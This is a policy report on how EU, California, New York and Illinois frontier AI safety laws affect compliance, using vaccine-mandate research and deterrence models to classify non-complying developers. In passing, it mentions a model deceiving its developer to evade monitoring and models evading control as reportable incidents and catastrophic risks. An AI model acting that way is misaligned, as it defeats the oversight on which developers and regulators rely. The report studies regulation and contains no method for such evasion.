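# How mandatory AI safety requirements change compliance across developer types

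## What the laws require and of whom

Mandatory AI safety requirements are legal duties on companies that develop artificial intelligence models. A company may have to test a model for dangerous capabilities, publish a plan for handling severe risks, or report serious incidents to a government office, or face a fine or another consequence. Before 2025, companies in Europe and the United States that did this work mostly did it voluntarily. The European Union's rules for the most capable general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California's law took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that start on 1 January 2027.

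The duties fall mainly on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Several of them were already testing their models and publishing safety plans, so it is unclear how much of the safety work the laws require before release would have happened anyway. *Additional compliance* is safety behaviour that occurs because of a mandate (a legal requirement backed by a consequence for those who do not meet it). Suppose one company has tested whether each new model can help with biological weapons since 2023 and continues after a law requires it, while a rival runs its first such test because of the law. Only the rival's test is additional, however good the first company's tests are.

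The kind of compliance a law produces also matters. *Formal compliance* means producing the required document or filing, such as a risk plan that a company's lawyers draft from the headings in the statute. *Substantive compliance* means changing how the company tests, protects or releases its models, such as holding a model back for a month because a safeguard failed its test. A new document can be fully additional and still be only formal compliance if the company changes nothing else.

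### Frameworks, model reports and incident reports

The central document in these laws is the safety framework, in which a developer states how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), lists ten matters a framework must describe. These include the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that then apply, the use of outside assessors, and the protection of the model's weights (the numerical parameters produced by training, which give anyone who copies them the model). A risk is catastrophic only if the model would materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. It must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological,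 radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

Each developer writes its own rules under those headings and then has to keep them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and has compared the four laws, points out that a framework's commitments become legally binding, so a state can fine a developer for breaking them. A company that published a framework years ago may therefore face fines for breaking its existing promises, even if it writes nothing new, which gives it a reason to promise less.

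A developer publishes a transparency report for a single model, before or at its release. Under SB 53, every frontier developer must include seven basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under their framework. They can put all of this in a system card or model card, the technical document that developers commonly issue with a new model.

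Critical incident reports go to a state office, and California exempts them from its public records law. Three of the four kinds of critical incident involve actual harm. These are theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. California allows 15 days from discovery to report an incident, and New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. All three states require notice within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

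The European rules have similar parts, but developers report mainly to a regulator rather than to the public. The EU's AI Act sets the duties, and a Code of Practice describes how a developer can meet them. Under the Code, a developer sends its framework and a report on each model to the European AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models, and publishes summaries only if managing the risk requires it. The Code is also more specific about the safety work itself. According to METR's summary, the model report has to justify why the remaining risks are acceptable, and outside evaluators should normally examine each new frontier model, with a recommended minimum of twenty business days' access. The American state laws contain no comparable standard for testing. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as one in which companies design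 their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims.

### Disclosure and approval

A *disclosure requirement* obliges a developer to publish or report something but leaves the release decision to the developer. An *approval requirement* obliges a developer to pass an outside review before release, so an authority can stop it. The three state laws impose disclosure requirements. The EU rules also require developers to assess and reduce risk, but they too let a developer release a model without waiting for permission. China's practice is closer to approval, as was the US government's use of export controls in 2026 to restrict access to two models.

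Some provisions in the four laws resemble a requirement for approval but fall short of one. From January 2027, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they have a current disclosure statement on file, and Illinois has copied the rule. The statement contains the company's names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and nobody reviews the model before accepting the statement. The EU's model report comes closer to approval, since the developer must submit it before putting the model on the market and must argue in it that the risks are acceptable. The AI Office can act on a poor report afterwards. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, notes that the Office's full investigation and enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026.

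The original version of New York's RAISE Act went further. PYMNTS reported that it prohibited a developer from deploying a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would not have needed approval, because they would have judged the risk first, but some releases would themselves have been unlawful. The final version, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026 according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains no such ban.

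### Coverage, thresholds and dates

The table shows the legal position in early December 2026. "Operations" means the total number of arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model, not the number per second.

| Law | Developers covered | Due before or at release | Dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models with systemic risk) and Code of Practice | Developers of models on the EU market that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train; the AI Office can exempt a model above the line or add one below it | Risk assessment and mitigation; under the Code, also a framework and a model report to the AI Office | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
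| California SB 53 | Frontier developers: more than 10²⁶ operations. Large frontier developers: also more than $500 million in revenue | All: basic transparency report. Large: published framework and summaries of risk assessments | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same two tiers as California | As California, with a more detailed framework; large developers also file a disclosure statement | In force from 1 January 2027 |
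| Illinois SB 315 | Same two tiers as California | As California; large developers also file a disclosure statement | In force from 1 January 2027; framework and yearly independent audit from 1 January 2028 |

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. It postponed duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which a separate part of the Act covers, but did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. General-purpose models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. For Illinois, National Law Review says the incident and transparency reporting duties start in 2028, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays only the framework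 and audit requirements.

The AI Act's duties are mandatory, and signing the Code of Practice is an optional way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code. Meta declined, and METR notes that a company that does not sign must show the authorities that it meets the Act in another adequate way.

The thresholds sort developers into four groups. A company whose largest training run used less than 10²⁵ operations is outside all four laws unless the AI Office singles out one of its models. A company with a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations and customers in Europe is subject to the EU rules but none of the American ones. At 2 × 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in revenue, the state laws require a company to disclose the seven basic facts about each frontier model and report any critical incident, but not to have a framework or publish a risk assessment. The full set of requirements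 applies only to companies above both the compute and revenue thresholds. Revenue includes that of affiliates, so a small laboratory inside a large corporation counts as large, while a well-funded start-up with little revenue does not.

In its findings, California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, though it acknowledged that such companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and need a further law. As a result, the developers most likely to lack the staff and money for safety work mostly have no duty to do it, at least under the state laws.

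For transparency reports, the computation threshold also applies to each model separately. If a company trains a very capable model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the states require no report on that model, even if they require reports on the company's other models. The EU can correct for this by designating the model. California's remedy is slower. Its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions. The department must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered, since they often have to guess at present. Ziosi and colleagues still list which companies to include as an open question of implementation. New York will publish a list of the large developers that have filed with it, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names OpenAI and Anthropic among those that must register by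 the start of 2027.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

The state thresholds probably cover only a handful of developers today, according to National Law Review. With so few companies, averages mean little, and a change of leadership at one company can outweigh any effect of a law. There is also no good comparison group, because too few companies fall just above or just below a threshold, and the smaller ones differ from the larger ones in money, staff and products as well as in legal duties.

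SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months, the AI Office has had its enforcement powers for four, and the New York and Illinois duties have yet to begin. The first anonymised summaries of incident reports are due from January 2027 in California, from January 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois. Because the definition of an incident is so demanding, a summary with no entries could mean either that no incidents occurred or that nobody reported them.

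Outsiders can check formal compliance by looking at a company's website. Substantive compliance is much harder to check, because the state laws let developers redact what they publish and the fullest European documents go to the AI Office. Illinois's auditors will have access to unredacted material from 2028, which should help. But on METR's reading of the act, they will check only whether a developer followed its framework, not whether its models are safe.

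The gap between what the laws require and what leading developers already did was probably small from the start. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry practice, and justified the law by the inconsistency of what they reported. New York's legislature used almost the same words. In May 2024, some 20 leading companies had signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises made at an international summit. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, finds that the more demanding state bills failed and that the ones that became law mirror industry practice. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which included a duty to be able to shut a model down, and legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from both SB 53 and RAISE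 before the final texts. The laws are therefore likely to make leading developers report more consistently and keep promises they might otherwise have dropped, though the second effect is nearly impossible to observe because no one can see which promises would have been dropped. A larger effect, if there is one, should appear among covered developers that had published little.

Even there, it would be hard to say which law was responsible. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state acts together as a de facto national standard, and National Law Review advises companies to build a single compliance framework for all of them. Companies also had time to prepare for California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, three months before it took effect and a few weeks after the European duties had begun. A developer that published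 its first framework that autumn may have been complying with the European rules, preparing for California's or copying its competitors, and an outsider who has only the document cannot tell which.

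## Policy salience and the three kinds of non-complier

How much compliance a law adds depends on how much pressure it puts on developers that weren't already doing what it requires, and on why they weren't. Researchers have studied both factors in childhood vaccination, because governments enforce vaccine requirements with very different penalties and parents leave children unvaccinated for very different reasons.

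Katie Attwell, a political scientist, and Mark Navin, a philosopher, proposed a way of comparing vaccine mandates in *Childhood Vaccination Mandates* (2019). They object to treating these mandates as a single kind of policy, since parents may face prison under one and only have to fill in a form under another. Their framework divides a mandate into four components (scope, sanctions, severity and selectivity) and derives a fifth attribute, salience, from them.

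### Attwell and Navin's framework

A mandate's scope is the set of vaccines it covers. In slides on the framework, Attwell and Navin contrast Belgium, which requires only the polio vaccine, with France, which went from three required vaccines to eleven in 2017.

Sanctions are the kinds of penalty a state can use to enforce a vaccine mandate. It can fine or imprison parents, make them liable if their unvaccinated child infects someone, keep the child out of school, or withhold money the family would otherwise receive. Navin and Attwell (2019), in *Vaccine mandates, value pluralism, and policy diversity*, add the most extreme sanction, vaccinating a child against the parents' wishes, which no state used at the time.

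Navin and Attwell treat severity, the size of the penalty, separately from the kind of sanction because the kind is a poor guide to the size. A state may criminalize vaccine refusal but impose only a small, one-time fine. Australia does not criminalize refusal, but it withholds childcare rebates of up to $7,500 per child per year, according to Navin and Largent's *Improving Nonmedical Vaccine Exemption Policies*. For many families, losing the rebate matters far more than a small fine would.

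Selectivity concerns who enforces the mandate and who escapes it. Navin and Attwell distinguish legal exemptions, which parents can look up in advance, from selective enforcement, where an official decides case by case whether to excuse someone. Exemptions also differ in how much effort they require. Ontario asked objecting parents for a notarized affidavit, and Michigan has required an education session since 2015.

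Some governments leave enforcement of vaccine mandates to people outside the health service. When California abolished nonmedical exemptions, schools and daycare centres had to turn unvaccinated children away. Attwell and Navin (2019) point out in *Firing a Shot* that private schools need tuition fees and public schools need enrolment numbers to get state funding, so both have a reason to admit children whose vaccinations are overdue.

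Salience is the total burden that the state places on those who remain unvaccinated. An analyst considers all four components and judges whether one mandate is more burdensome than another, or than its own earlier version, because the framework has no formula for salience. The components depend on one another, since even a large fine adds little burden if nobody collects it or if every parent can get an exemption by ticking a box. Before 2017, Italy's mandate covered four childhood vaccines but had almost no salience because the state enforced no penalty on parents who refused them.

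### Salience and visibility

In everyday English, "salient" means "standing out". Attwell and Navin use "salience" for a burden, which may be heavy whether or not anyone has noticed it. *Visibility* is a better word for how aware those bound by a mandate are of it and how much attention they pay to it.

New York City's response to a measles outbreak in April 2019 shows how a policy's visibility can differ from its salience. The mayor declared a public health emergency, and the city required vaccination in the affected area, with fines of $1,000 for refusing. *Hitting the spot* (Attwell, 2019) reports that the city did not announce random checks. Officials hoped that the declaration would persuade people to take the disease seriously. The order was therefore very visible, but its salience depended on how often people would actually have to pay the fine.

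In the opposite case, a start-up might train its first model with more than 10²⁵ operations and sell it in Europe without having read the AI Act. It would already face a possible fine of millions of euros, and it would probably have missed its first duty, to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold. Raising the maximum fine would not change this company's behaviour, but a letter from the AI Office might change it within days.

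Visibility also matters for working out when a law began to affect behavior. Between August 2025 and August 2026, the EU's duties applied to general-purpose models, but the Commission could not yet fine their developers. A company that improved its testing during that year may have been preparing for when fines became possible, or it may make a habit of obeying the law. Either would count as additional compliance if the company would not have acted without the law, but only the first depends on the size of the fine.

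### How heavily the Californian and European rules weigh

The four components also apply to AI, with one adjustment. Vaccination mandates usually cover every child and then exempt some, whereas the AI laws use thresholds to exclude most companies from the start. These thresholds have the same effect as an automatic exemption, so they belong under selectivity.

| Component | California SB 53 | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk |
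| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity |
| Sanctions | Civil fine | Fine; orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Severity | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
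| Selectivity: enforcer | State attorney general | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Selectivity: who or what escapes | Companies below the thresholds; redacted material; misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith | Models below the threshold, unless designated; models above it whose developer shows that they pose no systemic risk |

SB 53 has an unusual scope because each large developer defines part of it in its own framework. The state can then fine a developer that doesn't follow the framework it wrote.

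The European sanctions go beyond fines. An order to withdraw a model resembles keeping an unvaccinated child out of school, since both take away access to something. The AI Office may also conduct its own evaluation of a model if the developer's documents leave doubts about compliance. That is the nearest equivalent to vaccinating a child against the parents' wishes, because the authority does the safety work whether or not the developer agrees.

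The penalties differ most in severity. California can fine a company with $50 billion in annual revenue at most $1 million per violation, or 0.002% of that revenue. The Commission can fine the same company up to 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion. California would have to prove 1,500 violations, each deserving the maximum fine, to reach that amount.

The gap between the Californian and European maximum fines is much smaller for a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold above which California's full duties apply. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of its revenue, and the European maximum is €15 million. Relative to revenue, California's fixed cap is a hundred times larger for this company than for the one with $50 billion. Withholding Australia's childcare rebate has the same weakness as a sanction, since a rich family can give up the rebate more easily than a poor one.

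These are maximum fines, and both laws tell the authorities to consider how serious the violation was. Even so, the Californian maximum is low enough to affect a company's decisions. Suppose a developer's framework promises to hold back a model until a safeguard passes its test, and a week's delay would cost $70 million in sales. If the developer releases the model anyway, the fine for that violation is at most $1 million. The developer might also lose customers or staff because of a public lawsuit, and those losses could well be larger than the fine. But Attwell and Navin's definition of salience excludes them because they come from other people's reactions, not from the state.

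In California, only the attorney general can sue for the fines, and that office has many other laws to enforce, while the Commission has a specialised office for general-purpose models. Both authorities can choose which cases to pursue, which is selective enforcement in Navin and Attwell's sense. Outside evaluators in Europe and, later, auditors in Illinois may take over some of the checking, but an auditor chosen and paid by its client has some of the same reasons to be lenient as a private school that needs tuition fees.

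SB 53 is also lenient about redactions. A developer may remove material from a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must explain the redaction as far as it can and keep the full text for five years. The developer itself makes the initial decision to redact, whereas parents who want a medical exemption need a doctor to sign it.

SB 53 is weakest for frontier developers below the revenue threshold. They have some duties, but the act's penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The attorney general could perhaps sue a smaller developer under California's general unfair competition statute, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

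In *Hortatory Mandates*, Cortez and Wiley (2023) use that term for laws whose form and function conflict. One kind uses mandatory language but has no penalties or means of enforcement, which fits SB 53's rules for smaller frontier developers. The other kind sounds like advice but creates legal obligations. The EU's Code of Practice is closer to this kind, since a company that declines to sign it must still comply with the AI Act. Cortez and Wiley argue that policymakers regularly use both kinds for practical purposes, not merely as symbols. A smaller developer may well publish what SB 53 requires because it is the law, even though it would face very few consequences for not doing so.

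For a large developer that does not comply, the European rules are much more salient than California's, at least as written. For a smaller frontier developer with European customers, they are almost the only salient rules. A few years of lenient enforcement in the EU or strict enforcement in California could change that ranking.

### Complacent, constrained and committed developers

The same burden affects people differently depending on why they have not complied. *Childhood Vaccination Mandates* covers people who are unvaccinated because of complacency, social disadvantage, or refusal, which can be more or less committed. Elsewhere, Attwell divides them more simply into the "can'ts", whom vaccination services fail to reach, and the "won'ts", who refuse.

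In AI, the three groups are complacent, constrained and committed non-compliers. A complacent developer could comply and does not object to the requirement, but has not made it a priority. A constrained developer lacks the money, staff, knowledge or access it needs to comply. A committed developer has considered the requirement and refuses it, on principle or as a settled strategy. No study appears to have sorted AI developers in this way. This report applies the groups to companies by analogy, and the signs suggested below for recognising each type are untested hypotheses.

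In a review of vaccine take-up, the Irish research institute ESRI describes complacency as perceiving a low risk of disease and therefore giving vaccination a low priority. A complacent AI developer believes its models are not yet dangerous, or assumes somebody in the company is looking into it. It has engineers who could run the tests, but they are busy with the next release.

Such a company would look inactive and uncontroversial. It has never publicly criticised the requirement. It runs many tests of its models' coding and mathematics, so it has the skills and computers for testing, but it publishes nothing about dangerous capabilities. Any safety framework it has is old and refers to models it no longer sells. The most telling sign would be a quick response to slight pressure, such as a complete filing two weeks after a reminder.

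A complacent developer should respond to a mandate of modest salience, as long as it knows the mandate exists. *Vaccine Acceptance in the Age of Mandates* (Attwell, 2017) compares several designs for vaccination policy and treats even a requirement with exemptions as a cue from the state to complacent parents. Removing the exemptions mainly affects parents who reject vaccines, because they then lose access to schools or benefits. If companies behave similarly, a firm deadline and a named official who checks the filings would achieve most of the possible improvement in compliance among complacent developers, and a tenfold increase in the fine would add little.

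It is less clear whether a complacent company would do more than write the document, but the experience of hospitals in New York State is encouraging. State laws required them to disclose information about breastfeeding to patients. The Regulatory Review's *There is More to Mandatory Disclosure than Meets the Eye* (2014) describes how reviewing policies and releasing data repeatedly drew the attention of managers and staff. Managers of maternity units appear to have used that pressure to change hospital practice before patients asked for it. An AI company could change its practices too if the person who writes the report has the authority to order a missing test. If its lawyers write the report alone, the company can file on time and remain complacent.

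Constrained developers would behave differently. In vaccination, these are families who live too far from a clinic or can't get there during its opening hours, and refugees whom the health service does not reach. Attwell and Hannah count both hesitancy and failures to provide free, accessible vaccines among the causes of low coverage. A constrained AI company might have forty employees, none of whom knows enough biology to judge whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen would work. Another might build its product on a larger company's model and have no access to the training data it would need to examine.

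Such a company leaves evidence that it tried. It asks the regulator what a requirement means or requests more time, and it publishes a risk assessment that relies on public test questions because it could not afford specialists. It complains about cost and feasibility. Even a very rich company may be unable to show that a model would not deceive its overseers, because nobody has yet devised a conclusive test.

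Higher fines should produce little additional compliance from constrained companies. A company that cannot run a test still cannot run it when the fine doubles, although it may publish a more impressive document or leave the market. Supplying the missing resource helps more, for example through shared test sets, public funding for outside evaluators or a longer deadline. For vaccination, Attwell recommends free vaccines at convenient times and places, with reminders and follow-up. The state AI laws mostly exempt constrained companies instead of giving them this kind of help.

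Complacent companies have a reason to present themselves as constrained, since a lack of staff is a more respectable excuse than forgetting. One way to tell the two apart is to offer a free evaluation. A constrained company should accept quickly, while a complacent one may not respond until the offer comes with a deadline. The test is imperfect, because a company might refuse for fear of what the evaluators would find.

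When people argue about mandates, they usually have committed non-compliers in mind. Attwell and Navin explain this group's refusal in terms of legitimacy. People may obey a law they think is mistaken if it is consistent with their fundamental values, and may feel entitled to disobey a sensible law that is not. Some parents believe that only they may make medical decisions for their children. A developer might believe that publishing a model's weights is a form of free speech, or that a foreign government has no right to inspect its research.

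A committed developer would give reasons for its refusal, probably in public, and keep giving them after officials offered help and extended the deadline. It might challenge the law in court or withhold its products from the jurisdiction. Lobbying against a bill is weak evidence of this kind of refusal, since a company can oppose a law and then obey it. Meta's decision not to sign the EU's Code of Practice doesn't establish it either, because the Act allows other ways of complying.

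Small penalties should have almost no effect on this group, and large ones may drive it away. Navin and Largent expected California's most passionate vaccine refusers to take their children out of school when the state abolished nonmedical exemptions. The state would lose its oversight of those children and its strongest means of persuading their parents. A developer that can stop selling in Europe has a similar way out. If it also publishes its model's weights, people in Europe can keep using the model while the AI Office has less power over the company.

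A government can deal with committed refusal in two broad ways. It can allow refusal but attach a burden to it. Attwell notes that vaccination schemes in several places proved relatively uncontroversial when parents could decline after counselling or a class. An AI law could similarly let a company omit a test if it published its reasons and a senior executive signed them. Or the government can punish refusal directly. Attwell and Navin (2023), in *Eliminating nonmedical exemptions*, call mandates that do this "unencumbered" and warn that they bring new problems of implementation and enforcement. An AI law that punished refusal would need a sanction that a determined company could not treat as a business expense, such as exclusion from a market it depends on.

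Many vaccination researchers would not worry much about the committed few. *The Ethics of Selective Mandatory Vaccination for COVID-19* notes that mandates generally target hesitant people, not those who are staunchly opposed. Hesitant people have doubts but will comply if refusing becomes inconvenient or if they see others contributing. Some developers probably resemble them, including any that would comply if their rivals had to. The three types include no separate category for these companies, although the "more or less" in Attwell and Navin's "more or less committed" allows for them.

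The vaccination analogy is weakest when a few developers still refuse to comply. A vaccination programme can succeed while a few families refuse, because high coverage protects everyone else. Testing by nine AI companies does not protect anyone from a dangerous model made by a tenth. A mandate that gets every complacent developer to comply, but no committed refuser, might therefore produce a high compliance rate and still miss the company that matters most. Compliance is also less clear-cut than it is with vaccination, because a risk assessment can be anything from a year's work to two paragraphs.

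### Older classifications of firms

Researchers on business regulation were classifying non-compliant companies long before Attwell and Navin's work. In *The "Criminology of the Corporation" and Regulatory Enforcement Strategies* (1984), Robert Kagan and John Scholz described three images of the firm that breaks a rule. The amoral calculator breaks it when the expected profit exceeds the expected penalty. The political citizen is generally willing to obey but resists rules its managers consider unreasonable. The organisationally incompetent firm means to comply but fails because of poor management, for example because head office does not know what a plant is doing.

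Each image implies a different role for the inspector: policeman toward the calculator, politician toward the political citizen and consultant toward the incompetent firm. Kagan and Scholz thought that all three images were partly right and that mistaking one kind of firm for another did harm. An inspector who treats a political citizen as a criminal, for example, may teach it to fight every order. Attwell similarly warns that hectoring worried parents can push them toward the sceptics.

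Two of these images correspond roughly to the vaccination types. The political citizen resembles a committed non-complier but is milder. It objects to particular rules and may change its mind if the regulator gives good reasons or amends the rule. The incompetent firm covers both constrained and complacent developers. Kagan and Scholz's category also includes a constraint that is easy to miss in a large AI company, which may have enough staff and still fail to report an incident because the engineer who noticed it did not know whom to tell.

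The amoral calculator does not fit any of the three types well. It has thought about the requirement, so it is not complacent, and it has the means to comply. It might count as committed if its strategy is settled, but it will drop that strategy when the fine changes. In the earlier example of the $70 million delay, a calculating developer would release the model if the fine were $1 million and wait if it were $1.5 billion and likely enough. A developer that refused on principle would refuse under either fine, or leave the market. An outsider has trouble telling the two apart until the fine changes.

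This matters most when setting the size of penalties. A complacent developer needs a reminder more than a larger fine, and a constrained one needs help. The case for fines proportional to revenue therefore depends largely on how many developers weigh the penalty against the cost of complying, and we can infer little about that from the three vaccination types. It makes sense to treat this calculation as a separate motive that any company can have, including one that was complacent until a reminder led it to look up the penalty.

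In work on taxpayers, including *Dancing with Tax Authorities* (2003), the Australian social scientist Valerie Braithwaite identified five motivational postures, or stances that people take toward an authority. Committed people believe in the system and want to do right by it. Capitulators accept the authority's power and do as it asks. Resisters think the authority is unfair and openly oppose it. Disengaged people have stopped caring what the authority wants, and game-players treat the law as something they can shape to their own advantage.

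Her vocabulary can mislead readers who know the vaccination literature, because "commitment" in her scheme means commitment to the system. What that literature calls a committed non-complier, she would call resistant or disengaged. The distinction is useful because a resistant company still argues with the regulator and might be won over by fairer treatment, while a disengaged one no longer responds.

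The category of game-playing describes behaviour that the three types of non-complier leave unclear. A developer that stops a training run at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the state threshold, may be following the exact wording of the law, which would make it a complier even though the law has produced no safety work. Capitulation can also lead to compliance that is only formal, because a company that files whatever the AI Office asks for, without believing any of it is useful, has little reason to change how it tests its models.

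Braithwaite's postures describe willingness to comply but leave out ability. A small company can be fully committed to the system, in her sense, and still have nobody who can run a biological risk test. Kagan and Scholz cover ability, and the vaccination types separate a lack of resources from a lack of attention more clearly than either of the older schemes. None of these authors had AI developers in mind.

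### One company, several types

The types describe how a company relates to a particular duty, so one company can fit several types at once. Imagine a developer with $2 billion in revenue, subject to both SB 53 and the EU rules. It has no procedure for reporting critical incidents, because it has never had an incident and nobody has thought about how to report one. It has tried to test whether its model could evade human control, but its two specialists left and it cannot replace them. It refuses to give outside evaluators access to an unreleased model because its founders regard secrecy as essential. It publishes its transparency reports a month late because it has worked out that California is unlikely to sue over a delay.

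This company is complacent about incidents, constrained in its testing, committed to refusing outside access and calculating about deadlines. A reminder would probably fix the complacency within weeks. Shared tests or seconded experts might help with the testing. Ending the refusal of access would take either a strong sanction or an arrangement that protects the company's secrets, and ending the late reports would take a fine that somebody actually imposes. A single large penalty for non-compliance would apply to all four problems, but it would be unnecessary for the complacency and nearly useless for the testing constraints.

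Companies also change type, and departments within one company can differ, but an outsider sees only that a document is missing. A complacent developer that starts work on a risk assessment may discover that it lacks the expertise, and so become constrained. If the regulator fines it while it is trying to hire someone, its managers may conclude that the law is unfair and begin to resist. Within one company, the safety team may want to publish a test result when the product team does not.

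For that reason, a developer's record before a law is weak evidence of its type. A company that had published no safety framework by 2025 might have belonged to any of the groups. Its response to a change would be better evidence, especially if the change affected only one motive, as would a reminder with no new penalty, free help with no new deadline, or a larger fine with everything else the same. Real laws tend to change several of these at once. California's law brought a deadline, a fine and a good deal of publicity, so a framework published soon afterwards could have come from a complacent company that had finally noticed the issue or from a calculating one that had decided complying was cheaper than risking the fine.

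## What formal models predict

A formal model cannot reveal why a particular company has not complied. It can show what a company with a given motive would do if the penalty, the chance of detection or its rivals' behaviour changed. The simplest model fits the calculating company. The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people break a law when they expect more from doing so than from spending the same time and money on something else. He wrote the expected value of an offence as

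*p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*)

where *Y* is what the offender gains, *p* is the probability of conviction, *f* is the punishment expressed in money, and *U* converts money into satisfaction. The gain can include non-monetary rewards, so the formula has room for someone who enjoys defying the law.

### Comparing the penalty with the cost

For a company that cares only about its average profit, Becker's formula reduces to the gain minus *p* × *f*. A developer that ignores a safety law gains whatever compliance would have cost. It should therefore comply when

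*C* + *D* < *p* × (*F* + *R* + *M*)

- *C* is the direct cost of compliance, such as staff, computing and outside evaluators.
- *D* is the profit the developer loses by releasing its model later.
- *p* is the chance that the authority discovers the violation and imposes a sanction.
- *F* is the fine.
- *R* is the profit the developer loses because customers, staff or investors react to the sanction.
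- *M* is the profit it loses if the authority restricts the model or orders it off the market.

A newspaper could expose a missing risk assessment before any authority acted, in which case *R* would need a probability of its own.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a shorter version of this condition to companies that handle personal data in India. In its illustration, compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, the maximum fine is 2.5 billion, the reputational loss is 1 billion, and the chance of a breach that leads to a sanction is 15%. Breaking the law then costs 525 million rupees on average, and compliance is cheaper as long as the chance of a sanctioned breach is above 2.9%. With a fine that large, the regulator's ability to detect violations matters more than a further increase.

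An invented example shows how the result depends on the type of developer. Suppose compliance costs $20 million, including delay, and *R* and *M* are zero. One law carries a $1 million fine with a 50% chance of enforcement, so the expected penalty is $0.5 million. Another carries a $1.5 billion fine with a 5% chance of enforcement, so the expected penalty is $75 million.

| Developer | Cost of complying | Expected penalty of $0.5 million | Expected penalty of $75 million |
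| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calculating | $20 million | Does not comply | Complies |
| Committed | $20 million, plus $100 million that it places on refusing | Refuses | Refuses |
| Constrained | $20 million, but it has only $5 million to spend | Cannot comply | Leaves the market or ignores the law |
| Complacent | $200,000, because it already has the staff and tools | Complies once it notices | Complies once it notices |

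The $1 million fine would not make the calculating developer comply even if enforcement were certain, while the $1.5 billion fine would do so with only a 1.3% chance of enforcement. The committed developer would also comply if that chance rose above 8%. The model is limited because it assumes that a large enough expected fine would make any developer comply, so it cannot represent a founder who would rather close the company.

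The constrained developer does better to stay in the market and risk the fine if it expects more than $75 million in profit there, and to leave if it expects less. The example uses the same fine for every company to keep the arithmetic simple. A fine set as a share of turnover would be far smaller for this developer. The complacent developer acts as if *p* were zero until somebody tells it about the law, so the law's visibility affects its behavior more than *F* does.

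The law causes only some of this compliance, since a developer whose customers insist on tested models would run the tests anyway. Among developers that know about the law and can afford to comply, raising the expected penalty from $0.5 million to $75 million changes the behaviour only of those whose total cost of complying lies between the two figures. If nearly all frontier developers have costs outside that range, the larger penalty will achieve little.

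Becker also considered whether a government should raise fines or catch more offenders. A 50% chance of a $30 million fine and a 5% chance of a $300 million fine both cost a company $15 million on average. A company that is indifferent to risk treats them alike, a cautious one worries more about the larger fine, and one that seeks risk worries more about the likelier fine. Because catching offenders uses up resources while a fine mostly transfers money, Becker concluded that the cheapest way to deter offenders who do not seek risk is to enforce rarely and fine very heavily.

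California's cap prevents the state from following that advice. The European Commission could follow it, but Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict if the punishment is severe. Officials might also hesitate to fine a company a billion dollars over a weak risk assessment. Raising *F* would then lower *p* and could weaken the deterrent.

The condition may also underpredict compliance. Around 1980, American firms mostly obeyed environmental rules even though inspections were rare and the expected fine was less than the cost of complying.

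### Developers that would comply if their rivals had to

The cost of delay, *D*, depends on what other companies do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a developer that postpones a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. A developer might therefore be willing to wait only if its competitors waited too.

In the invented example, suppose $4 million of the $20 million pays for testing and the other $16 million is sales lost to rivals that release first. If the rivals have to run the same tests, customers have no rival release to switch to in the meantime, and the lost sales fall to $3 million. Compliance now costs $7 million. With an expected penalty of $10 million, this developer complies only if its rivals do.

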